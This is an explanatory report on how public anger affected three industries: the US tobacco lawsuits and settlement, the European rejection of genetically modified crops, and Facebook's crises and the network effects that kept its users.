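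Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked since she was a teenager, sued three tobacco companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages in any such case. The jurors also decided that she bore 80% of the responsibility for her illness, which defeated the claim that one of the companies had failed to warn her. An appeals court threw out the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal advertising law pre-empted claims that companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertisements after 1969. This made the warning that Congress had imposed on the companies one of their best defences. Smokers could still sue for fraud, but Cipollone's family dropped its case soon after the ruling.

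The internal documents made fraud much easier to argue. On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks *The New York Times* was reporting on Brown & Williamson papers that contradicted them. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages of them. An anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and the university put them online in 1995.

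Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit in May 1994. Its attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had chosen the risk. The state could also use statistics to estimate what smoking had cost across thousands of patients, without proving what had made each of them ill. The legal theory was that the companies had enriched themselves by leaving taxpayers to cover costs that the companies should have paid. *A Complex Achievement* describes the result as a shift of legal focus from the responsibility of dying smokers to that of the companies. Private lawyers paid most of the early costs in exchange for a share of any winnings, so the companies could no longer win by exhausting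 the other side. Lawyers suing social media companies have since borrowed parts of this model.

These cases had weaknesses. No state had won a verdict when the companies settled, and some courts had dismissed part or all of a state's claims. The companies could also argue that states had collected cigarette taxes for decades, and that smokers who died early had saved them money on pensions and nursing homes. But the companies faced more than 40 of these lawsuits at once, the documents coming to light were increasingly damaging, and a single defeat might have bankrupted them. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others in 1996, and the next year it admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive.

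### The Master Settlement Agreement

The companies first tried to settle the lawsuits against them collectively in June 1997, with a deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The deal needed an act of Congress because it would have limited the lawsuits that anyone could bring. Senators raised the amount the companies would pay and removed much of their protection from lawsuits. The companies then spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill, which failed in June 1998. Four states had meanwhile settled on their own, and in November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46.

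The companies agreed to make annual payments for ever, which the states expected to total $206 billion by 2025. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded merchandise and paid product placement in films. They also closed three trade bodies, including the Tobacco Institute, and opened millions of internal documents to the public. According to Massachusetts' official account, *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, they paid a further $250 million for a charitable foundation and $1.45 billion for public education.

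In return, the states dropped their claims. The agreement did not protect the companies from class actions or lawsuits by individual smokers, as the Public Health Law Center notes in *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019), and those cases continued. In 2000 a Florida jury ordered the companies to pay $145 billion, but higher courts threw out the award. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades, but she had no power to make them hand over their past profits.

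The way the companies paid mattered more to them than the total. Damages for past conduct are a fixed debt that a company owes regardless of future sales, so it cannot easily pass them on to customers. The settlement payments instead depended on current sales, like a tax on each pack. All the main companies paid, so they could raise prices together. On the day of the agreement, the biggest companies began raising prices by 45 cents a pack. The first four state settlements had worked in much the same way. A critical account published by the FTC describes small damages followed by what was in effect a national tax, with Florida collecting money on cigarettes made in Virginia and sold in California.

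Bulow (1998) estimated that the failed 1997 deal would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profits while raising $13 billion for governments, with smokers paying most of the difference. *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), which Bulow wrote with fellow economist Paul Klemperer, called the 1998 agreement "equally flawed" but supported its limits on marketing. The agreement also led states to pass laws that made companies outside it pay comparable sums into escrow, which reduced the price advantage of newcomers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement a protectionist racket and noted that wholesale prices before tax had risen by nearly 80% since it began.

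The states could spend the settlement money on anything. In the 2016 financial year they expected to collect $25.8 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and to spend 1.8% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement*. They also had a financial interest in the companies' survival, because the payments would stop if nobody sold cigarettes.

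### Fewer cigarettes at higher prices

The companies stayed profitable because addicted customers respond only weakly to price. Economists usually estimate that in rich countries a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by about 4%. A company that raises its price by 10% therefore collects 5.6% more revenue (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056) while making fewer cigarettes. Raising prices works best when there are few competitors, and five companies still held 95% of the US cigarette market in 2022, according to *Mapping of US tobacco industry*. The companies also use discounts to keep customers who might otherwise quit. They spent more than $7.5 billion on promoting cigarettes in 2019, and 93.4% of that went to price cuts, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*.

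*Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) tracked nine large listed tobacco companies from 2008 to 2023. Altria, which makes Marlboro for the American market, sold 49.9% fewer cigarettes by the end of that period, but its tobacco revenue fell by only 12.6% after inflation. That implies its real revenue per cigarette rose by about 75%, although this figure is somewhat too high because Altria also sells other tobacco products. The nine companies' combined real revenue fell by 8.3%.

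This strategy seems to have become harder to sustain. Evans and colleagues found that gross profit per cigarette held steady or grew at most of the companies until 2016, then fell at several, including by 29% at Japan Tobacco and 52% at Gudang Garam in Indonesia. All nine companies' shares outperformed their home stock markets between 2008 and 2016, then underperformed them from 2016 to 2023. Altria lost about half its value relative to the New York market, and Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, lost 14%.

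Large tobacco companies have remained profitable despite the decline since 2016. In 2024 Altria shipped about 10% fewer cigarettes than the year before, yet its operating profit from smoked products held at nearly $11 billion. Philip Morris International reported operating income of about $13 billion on revenue of about $38 billion. Nearly two-fifths of that revenue came from heated tobacco, nicotine pouches and other smoke-free products. The company's shares rose strongly in 2024 and 2025.

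### Investors who refused to buy

Tobacco is also the best-studied case of public disapproval acting through investors. In *The price of sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) asked what happens to a company's shares when many investors avoid them on moral grounds. They compared 193 American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with companies of similar size and risk in related industries such as food, soft drinks and hotels. If disapproval mattered, pension funds, universities and other institutions open to public scrutiny should hold fewer of these "sin stocks", and the shares should be cheaper as a result.

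Institutions held about 23% of the average sin stock, against 28% of comparable companies, and the shortfall came from banks, insurers, pension funds and universities. Mutual funds and independent advisers, who face less scrutiny, did not hold significantly less. Sin stocks were 15% to 20% cheaper relative to earnings or assets, and they returned about 3% a year more than comparable shares between 1965 and 2006.

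When fewer investors are willing to hold a share, its price falls and the return to later buyers rises. Suppose a company's dividends grow by 4% a year and investors want a return of 12%. A share with a dividend of $1 next year is then worth 1 / (0.12 − 0.04) = $12.50. If the investors who are still willing to hold it want 14%, it is worth 1 / (0.14 − 0.04) = $10, or 20% less. Those who own the share when attitudes change take that loss, while later buyers earn the higher return. Tobacco fits this sequence. Hong and Kacperczyk found that tobacco shares trailed the market by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1965, while smoking was losing its respectability, though they warn that other changes in the business over so long a period could also explain this.

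Other researchers dispute the cause of the high returns. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that two ordinary features of sin companies, high profitability and cautious investment, fully explain them. Any company with those features has tended to do well, whatever it sells. A study by Richey, which Swedroe summarises in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, likewise found that the extra return shrank from at least 2.5% a year to 0.1% after accounting for these features. By contrast, Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, found that the extra return persisted from 2009 to 2018 and grew, which they attribute to the spread of ethical investment. Tobacco companies made up only 8 of the 56 sin stocks that existed in 2006, so the findings on both sides are only partly about tobacco.

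Even if Hong and Kacperczyk are right, a low share price puts little pressure on tobacco companies because they have rarely needed to sell new shares to grow. They earn more cash than they can usefully invest and return most of it to shareholders. A low price lets them buy back their own shares more cheaply. They can also borrow, and Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies carried about 19% more debt relative to their market value than the typical company.

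### The WHO treaty and generational bans

Governments outside the United States relied less on lawsuits and more on regulation. World Health Organization member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. It came into force in 2005 and now has more than 180 parties. The treaty commits them to tax tobacco, protect people from smoke indoors, put large warnings on packs, ban or restrict advertising, and keep the industry's interests out of health policy. It has no penalties for governments that ignore it, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

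World cigarette consumption fell from 5.9 trillion in 2008 to 4.7 trillion in 2023, according to figures in Evans and colleagues' study. It is uncertain how much the treaty contributed to this fall, because the governments keenest to apply it were often already acting against smoking. The China National Tobacco Corporation, a state monopoly, makes close to half of the world's cigarettes. It has no outside shareholders who could be pressured by public criticism, and the government depends on its revenue.

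The most ambitious new measure is the generational sales ban, which permanently prohibits tobacco sales to anyone born after a set date. New Zealand passed one in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. The Maldives adopted one in 2025. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law on 29 April 2026 and will ban tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The ban is not yet in force, and the first people it affects turn 18 in January 2027 (Hart, 2026, *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 becomes law*).

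These laws aim to end smoking, but they cost the companies little at first. Suppose people of every age from 18 to 77 buy the same number of cigarettes, so that a ban removes another one-sixtieth of today's sales each year and ends the market after 60 years. If a company discounts future income at 10% a year, the ban reduces the present value of its sales by only about 18%, compared with selling at today's level for ever. Current smokers can keep buying cigarettes, so politicians need not take anything away from existing voters, which helps explain how a complete ban could pass. The slow phase-in also gives the companies decades to find something else to sell, and gives later governments decades to repeal the ban.

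### Information, anger and price

Public anger at the tobacco companies was probably at its height in the mid-1990s, but smoking fell most slowly in that decade.

| Period | Adult smoking rate, start and end | Average fall per year (percentage points) | Main developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1990 | 42.4% to 25.5% | 0.7 | Health warnings, broadcast ban, first indoor bans |
| 1990–1998 | 25.5% to 24.1% | 0.2 | Leaked documents, congressional hearing, state lawsuits |
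| 1998–2012 | 24.1% to 18.1% | 0.4 | Settlement, higher taxes and prices, wider indoor bans |
| 2012–2025 | 18.1% to 9.1% | 0.7 | Further taxes and restrictions, spread of vaping |

About half of the decline in smoking had taken place by 1990, before most people had any proof that the companies had lied. College graduates quit much faster than people who had left school early, as one would expect if knowledge of the risk caused much of the decline. Smoking among high-school students rose during the scandals and reached 36.4% in 1997. The comparison is imperfect because Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack in 1993, which encouraged smoking, and a wider survey definition from 1992 hides part of the fall among adults. Even so, there is little sign that disgust with the companies persuaded many customers to stop.

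The National Association of Attorneys General, in *The Master Settlement Agreement*, notes that American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019. The settlement, which the association's members negotiated, does not deserve most of the credit, because Congress raised the federal tax by 62 cents a pack in 2009, states repeatedly raised their own, and many smokers later switched to vaping. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* found that the smoking rate fell twice as fast from 2013 to 2019 as from 2004 to 2012.

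Public anger worked mainly through officials and voters. It made suing tobacco companies attractive to elected attorneys general, and it made cigarette taxes easier to pass than most taxes. The effects of information and anger cannot be fully separated, because people were angry partly about what they had learned, and the early campaigns for smoke-free air drew on annoyance as much as on evidence. But health information alone would probably have reduced smoking a lot. Hostility to the companies brought taxes, indoor bans and the settlement sooner and made them go further. Those measures reduced the number of smokers over half a century without closing any of the major companies, which recovered much of the cost from the remaining smokers.

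## Genetically modified crops in Europe: a market closed by shops and governments

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists inserted in a laboratory. In most GM crops on sale, these genes let the plant survive a weedkiller or make it poisonous to certain insects. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. In the same years, GM ingredients disappeared from most food in European shops and European governments stopped approving new GM crops, although nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill.

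Shoppers had little reason to want genetically modified crops, a weakness the tobacco companies did not share, since smokers want cigarettes and will pay more for them. Soybeans that survive weedkiller benefited farmers and the company that sold the seed, but shoppers who bought biscuits made with them could not taste the difference and saved almost nothing.

### How opinion turned, 1996 to 1999

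Few Europeans took much notice of GM crops before 1996. The European Union had no common rules on them until 1990. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling tomato purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought more than a million cans.

On 20 March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe. Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of a GM soybean from Monsanto, the American company that led the GM crop industry. The first shipments arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace activists tried to stop them in port. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell.

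BSE and Dolly both worked as trigger events, though neither involved GM crops. After BSE, people trusted official assurances about food much less, and Dolly made it easy to portray biologists as meddling with nature. GM soybeans gave people something specific to object to. They made up only about 2% of the American crop in 1996, but exporters mixed them with the rest and refused to separate them. Soya was an ingredient in more than half of processed foods, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM kind.

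Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain, according to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Newspapers grew more hostile and campaigners more active over the same period, so the polls cannot show which moved opinion more. Activists pulled up trial crops and blocked ships, but the protests in these years were small. None drew tens of thousands of people, as marches against nuclear reactors had.

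### Supermarkets as the chokepoint

Campaigners had little hope of persuading Monsanto to give up its most promising product, so they put pressure on supermarkets instead. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets to customers and pressed the chains to state their policies on GM ingredients. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. The other large British chains followed in 1999, as did the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer worked with supermarkets in several other countries to look for suppliers of non-GM soya and maize.

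Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason the anti-GM movement was so effective. A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own names, and competed on reputation as well as price. A scare about an ingredient could therefore damage the chain itself. The chains gained nothing from GM soya and could buy conventional soya elsewhere. A small movement could therefore hurt the seed companies by putting pressure on supermarkets, without winning over farmers.

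A hypothetical supermarket chain illustrates why retailers had little reason to keep GM ingredients. It buys goods for £7.5 billion a year and sells them for £10 billion. Soya and maize ingredients make up 1% of its costs, or £75 million, and the GM versions are 5% cheaper, which saves it £3.75 million. If one shopper in 500 goes elsewhere because of them, the chain loses £20 million in sales and £5 million in gross profit, more than it saves. Its managers can decide to drop GM ingredients without forming an opinion on their safety.

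Medicine offers a rough test of the idea that GM food was vulnerable because its buyers gained nothing from it. Drug companies use the same basic technique to make insulin, which patients had an obvious reason to want, and *Opposition to transgenic technologies* remarks that protesters' posters never featured "Frankenpills". The exception was Germany, where Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with modified bacteria but started production only in 1998, after years of opposition and litigation. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, finds that the movement against genetic engineering affected the companies' decisions, although activists had no seats on their boards.

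### National bans and the moratorium

Some governments acted before the shops did. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, over the objections of most member states. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks, under a clause that let countries suspend an approved product they had reason to think dangerous. That April more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Green parties also joined governing coalitions in several countries, including France and Germany, which gave campaigners allies in the cabinet.

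The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, a de facto moratorium that no law required. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Ministers needed 62 of their 87 weighted votes to approve a crop, and the other ten countries had only 57. The Commission could legally approve a crop when ministers were deadlocked, as it had done with the maize, but it chose not to.

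According to Tiberghien and Papic, the EU's practice of leaving decisions on GM crops to committees of officials backfired because each dispute exposed how little legitimacy those decisions had. The disputes gave campaign groups, small countries and later a network of GM-free regions repeated chances to intervene. American states had no similar power to hold up a federal approval.

The moratorium ended after the EU adopted rules requiring labels on food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient was GM. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had unlawfully delayed approvals. European shops still did not bring GM food back.

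Shops and governments closed different parts of the market. Soya and maize that the EU had approved before the moratorium remained legal in food while it lasted, but food companies removed them anyway. The labelling rules then reinforced the shops' decision, since any chain that went back to GM ingredients would have to declare them on the packet. Governments did more than shops to keep GM crops out of the fields.

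Public pressure probably made much more difference to the outcome here than it did in the American nuclear industry. Sales of GM seed were growing every year in the Americas, so neither high cost nor weak demand from farmers explains why it failed in Europe. European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca had GM crops of their own to sell, which counts against the protectionism that some critics suspected. Timing and luck also mattered. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* concludes that peculiar circumstances let campaigners deflect the Commission "for a time", and calls this a rare achievement in EU policymaking.

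### Why the American campaign achieved less

American campaigners made similar arguments about the same crops. Schurman and Munro judge in *Targeting capital* that the American campaign had a negligible impact, while the British movement effectively closed its country's market. About half of the American soybean crop was GM by 1999, so farmers and grain traders had much to lose from a retreat. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label. American shops sold mostly manufacturers' brands, and food companies competed more on price and convenience. Americans had not been through a scandal like BSE, and they had more confidence in their food regulators.

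American opponents did win where a well-known brand or an export market was at risk, so "negligible" is slightly too strong. In 2000 McDonald's and other fast-food chains had their suppliers stop using Monsanto's insect-resistant potato, and Monsanto withdrew it the next year. Monsanto also shelved a GM wheat in 2004, after North American farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. These cases support Schurman's account, since McDonald's, like a British supermarket, had reason to avoid an argument over an ingredient it could easily replace.

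Opponents later pushed for labelling laws state by state. Vermont passed one in 2014, but in 2016 Congress pre-empted it with a national standard that let companies disclose GM ingredients through a code shoppers had to scan. By then most American shoppers had been eating GM food for nearly twenty years.

### What the companies did, and what it cost them

In 1998 Monsanto spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign that presented GM crops as a way to feed the world and reduce pesticide use, but opposition continued to grow. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) finds that the companies thought of their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, so the reaction largely took them by surprise. Much of the public saw them as secretive and aggressive.

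In October 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell seeds engineered to produce sterile plants. Critics feared that such seeds would force poor farmers to buy new seed every year. Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that month that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded. Two months later Monsanto agreed to merge with the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn, and Novartis and AstraZeneca announced plans to combine their farm businesses in a separate company, Syngenta. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, link the protests to decisions by some of the largest companies to invest less in agriculture, concentrate on a few crops or sell their farm divisions.

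The protests were one of several causes. Crop prices were low in the late 1990s, Monsanto had borrowed heavily to buy seed companies, and drug companies had found few benefits in owning farm businesses. The effects in Europe are easier to attribute to the backlash. Field trials of GM crops there fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and American officials estimated that US farmers lost about $300 million a year in maize exports to the EU. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

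Monsanto survived the loss of the European market. It became an independent company again in 2002 and made most of its money from GM seed in North and South America. Bayer bought it in 2018 for about $63 billion.

### Fields and animal feed

American farmers now grow GM crops on about 75 million hectares, and more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton is GM. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that Monsanto developed and the EU approved in 1998. They planted about 121,000 hectares of it in 2018 and roughly 50,000 in 2023, nearly all in Spain. A 2015 EU law let member countries ban cultivation without showing that a crop was dangerous, and 17 of them did so for their whole territory.

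The EU still imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM, to feed pigs, poultry and cattle. Meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label, so most supermarkets have had little reason to demand non-GM feed. Replacing the feed would also cost far more than changing the soya in a biscuit. Campaigners were therefore most successful where the GM ingredient was visible to shoppers and cheap to replace.

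### How well founded the safety claims were

The strongest objection to the campaign is that its claims about health were poorly supported. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed his data the next year and found the study too flawed to support his conclusions. A 2010 European Commission review of 130 EU-funded projects, involving more than 500 research groups, concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined hundreds of studies in 2016 and found no good evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than others.

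Some of the environmental claims were better founded. In British government farm trials reported in 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer insects of some kinds than conventional fields, because farmers could spray the GM crops with a more effective weedkiller. GM maize had the opposite result. The National Academies found no conclusive proof that GM crops had caused environmental damage, but they described weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkiller as a major problem for farmers. Opponents also objected to patents on seeds and to the power of a few companies, and feeding trials cannot resolve those objections.

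Campaigners could reasonably say in 1998 that GM food was too new for anyone to know its long-term effects, and that well-fed Europeans lost little by waiting. That argument weakened as evidence accumulated, but the restrictions remained. Mark Lynas, who had helped destroy GM trial crops in the 1990s, apologised in 2013 and later wrote a book defending the technology. *The Dubious Virtue of Apostasy*, a review in The Common Reader, objects that the book adds little on GM agriculture itself. A campaigner's change of mind is weak evidence compared with the scientific reviews.

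Campaigners beat the seed companies in about three years by putting pressure on supermarkets, even though the evidence that GM food harmed health was weak. Tobacco's opponents, who had strong evidence from 1950, needed decades. A supermarket drops an ingredient when keeping it costs more than replacing it, so this kind of pressure works about equally well whether or not the complaint is true, and its success is little evidence that campaigners have chosen the right target.

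Badly aimed pressure can also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. In 2002 Zambia, facing a famine, refused GM maize offered as food aid. Its government cited health risks, and also feared that GM maize would spread to the country's fields and that Zambia would then lose exports to Europe. Against campaigners' wishes, strict approval rules have also helped to protect the biggest seed firms from smaller competitors, because only large companies can easily afford to meet them.

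### The EU's rules on new genomic techniques

Since the 1990s scientists have developed new genomic techniques (NGTs), mainly gene editing, which alters a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on GM organisms covered plants made this way. The European Commission proposed looser rules for them in 2023. Parliament adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First reported in *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments*. The rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

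The law treats a plant as NGT-1 if its genetic changes are few and simple enough to have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, farmers can grow it much like any other crop. Plants with larger or more complex changes count as NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and countries may ban their cultivation. *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, in The Brussels Times, reports that organic farmers may not use either kind. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify as NGT-1. Monsanto and its rivals were selling those traits in the 1990s, so the law does little for the crops that started the dispute. *Review 606*, from the campaign group GMWatch, also says that the industry has won its case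 on gene-edited crops but has failed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

The food industry has changed sides since 1999. FoodDrinkEurope, which represents manufacturers, and Copa-Cogeca, the main farmers' lobby, both signed a statement supporting the new law. Some retailers opposed it and called for compulsory labels, according to stol.it's *Werden in Europa bald Pflanzen aus neuer Gentechnik angebaut?* (2026), which also cites surveys showing that large majorities of Europeans remain sceptical of genetic engineering in farming. But the issue has become less prominent. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 27% of respondents chose GM ingredients as a food risk that concerned them, fewer than chose pesticides or antibiotics in meat.

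Food made from NGT-1 plants will need no label in shops, so shoppers will not be able to identify it and campaigners will find it harder to embarrass a particular chain. Retailers could still refuse it, because seed bags must carry an NGT-1 label. A supermarket could require its suppliers to avoid such seed and keep records to prove it, though this would cost more than replacing GM soya did. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austria's GM-free food producers, says in *„Ohne Gentechnik hergestellt“ und Bio künftig noch wichtiger für Transparenz und Wahlfreiheit* (2026) that the country's voluntary GM-free label will continue, and expects it to become more important once the compulsory labels have gone.

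Opponents have challenged the law in court. Slovakia is suing the European Parliament and the Council, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. On 21 September 2026 eight companies and four farming associations asked the EU's General Court to annul the law. According to taz's *Agrarverbände klagen gegen Gentechnikverordnung der EU*, they argue that even a small genetic change can have large effects, and that pollen from NGT-1 crops will make it steadily harder for other farmers to stay GM-free.

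England, which is no longer bound by EU law, had already introduced its own looser rules. In July 2026 the High Court found that the government had made them unlawfully, because officials had repeatedly given the responsible minister wrong advice about his legal powers. The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* reports that, with correct advice, he might reasonably have considered stronger measures on labelling.

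## Social media: years of anger, few lost users, then courts and age limits

European shoppers could avoid GM soya without giving anything up, because supermarkets replaced it for them, but people who came to dislike Facebook had to leave it themselves and lose touch with whoever stayed. Between 2018 and 2021 the company, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, went through four public crises over privacy, hate speech and harm to teenagers. It still gained daily users every quarter until the last quarter of 2021. State attorneys general, juries and foreign parliaments later had more effect on the company, renamed Meta in October 2021, than users or advertisers did.

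### Four crises, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018 *The Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz's developer also collect information about their friends. Facebook later put the number affected at up to 87 million. "Delete Facebook" became a slogan, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify to Congress.

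The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 agreement on protecting users' data, and in July 2019 it announced a $5 billion penalty. This was by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had ever imposed, but only about 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year. Pension funds that owned shares sued the directors for ignoring the 2012 agreement. The two sides settled in 2025, on the second day of the trial. LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek report on the case, cites a source who expected the directors' insurance to cover the cost.

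In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP launched the Stop Hate for Profit campaign. They asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July because of the hate speech and misinformation it carried. More than 1,000 advertisers joined, and others, such as Unilever and Coca-Cola, paused their ad spending for similar reasons.

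The fourth crisis began in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* started publishing stories based on documents that Frances Haugen had copied while she was a product manager at Facebook. In one presentation, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October.

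The company's published results show how little these events affected its growth.

| Crisis | Daily Facebook users, before and after | Revenue for the year | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | 1.40 billion (December 2017) to 1.47 billion (June 2018) | $55.8 billion, up 37% | Fell about 18% in ten days, recovered by mid-May |
| FTC penalty, July 2019 | 1.59 billion (June 2019) to 1.66 billion (December 2019) | $70.7 billion, up 27% | Rose about 2% when news of the settlement leaked |
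| Advertiser boycott, July 2020 | 1.79 billion (June 2020) to 1.82 billion (September 2020) | $86.0 billion, up 22% | Fell 8% in a day, recovered within two weeks |
| Haugen disclosures, autumn 2021 | 1.91 billion (June 2021) to 1.93 billion (December 2021) | $117.9 billion, up 37% | Fell about 5% on 4 October, the day of a six-hour outage |

Facebook's user growth was weaker in richer markets than worldwide. Its daily users in the United States and Canada barely increased in 2018, and in Europe they fell by about 3 million that spring, which executives blamed on the EU's new privacy law. When the company warned in July 2018 that its growth would slow and its costs would rise, its shares fell 19% in a day, more than they had lost over Cambridge Analytica. Some of the extra cost was for security and content moderators, so public anger reduced profits somewhat.

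Many people also used Facebook less without giving it up. In a Pew survey in mid-2018, 42% of American adults who used Facebook said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. But the share of American adults who used Facebook was 68% at the start of 2018 and 69% a year later.

Facebook's daily users fell for the first time at the end of 2021, by about a million. In February 2022 Meta's shares dropped 26% in one day. Executives blamed competition from TikTok and a change by Apple, which since April 2021 had required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta expected Apple's change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Apple could restrict tracking on iPhones, a power Facebook's critics had never had. Its change also let people act on their worries about privacy by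 refusing tracking with one tap, without losing touch with their friends on Facebook.

### Why dislike did not become departure

A social network becomes more useful to each person as more of their friends join, which economists call a network effect. Other people's use can also make life worse for those who stay away, because they miss invitations, jokes and news. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both effects with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They gave the students three choices about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

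The first question was how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. The average answer among users was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The second question was the same, except that all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. The averages fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, so a good part of each app's value came from having other people on it.

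In the third choice, students said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university deactivate their accounts, themselves included. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. A student who wanted TikTok gone from campus would therefore still demand $55 to quit it on their own. The paper calls this a product market trap, in which people use something they would prefer did not exist.

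The cost of being left out can be calculated from the two valuations. The standard measure of an app's value compares using it with not using it while others still do, and by that measure TikTok was worth $55 to the average user. Compared with a world without TikTok, however, using it left the average user $24 worse off. Being the only one to leave TikTok for four weeks would therefore leave the average user about $79 worse off than if the app didn't exist ($55 + $24). The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss of $53.

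Opinions varied widely around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone deactivate, while many others were glad the apps existed. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the main reason people gave for staying on an app they wished did not exist, named by 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users. When the team repeated the experiment with map apps, which people feel little social pressure to use, students valued them even if everyone else had to give them up too.

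The dollar figures should not be taken too literally. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to join the deactivation study, and people who dislike an app may be more likely to do so. The team would carry out a campus-wide deactivation only if it recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey estimated the chance of that at about 45%. The answers also depend on the question. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than would pay to have it removed from campus for a month.

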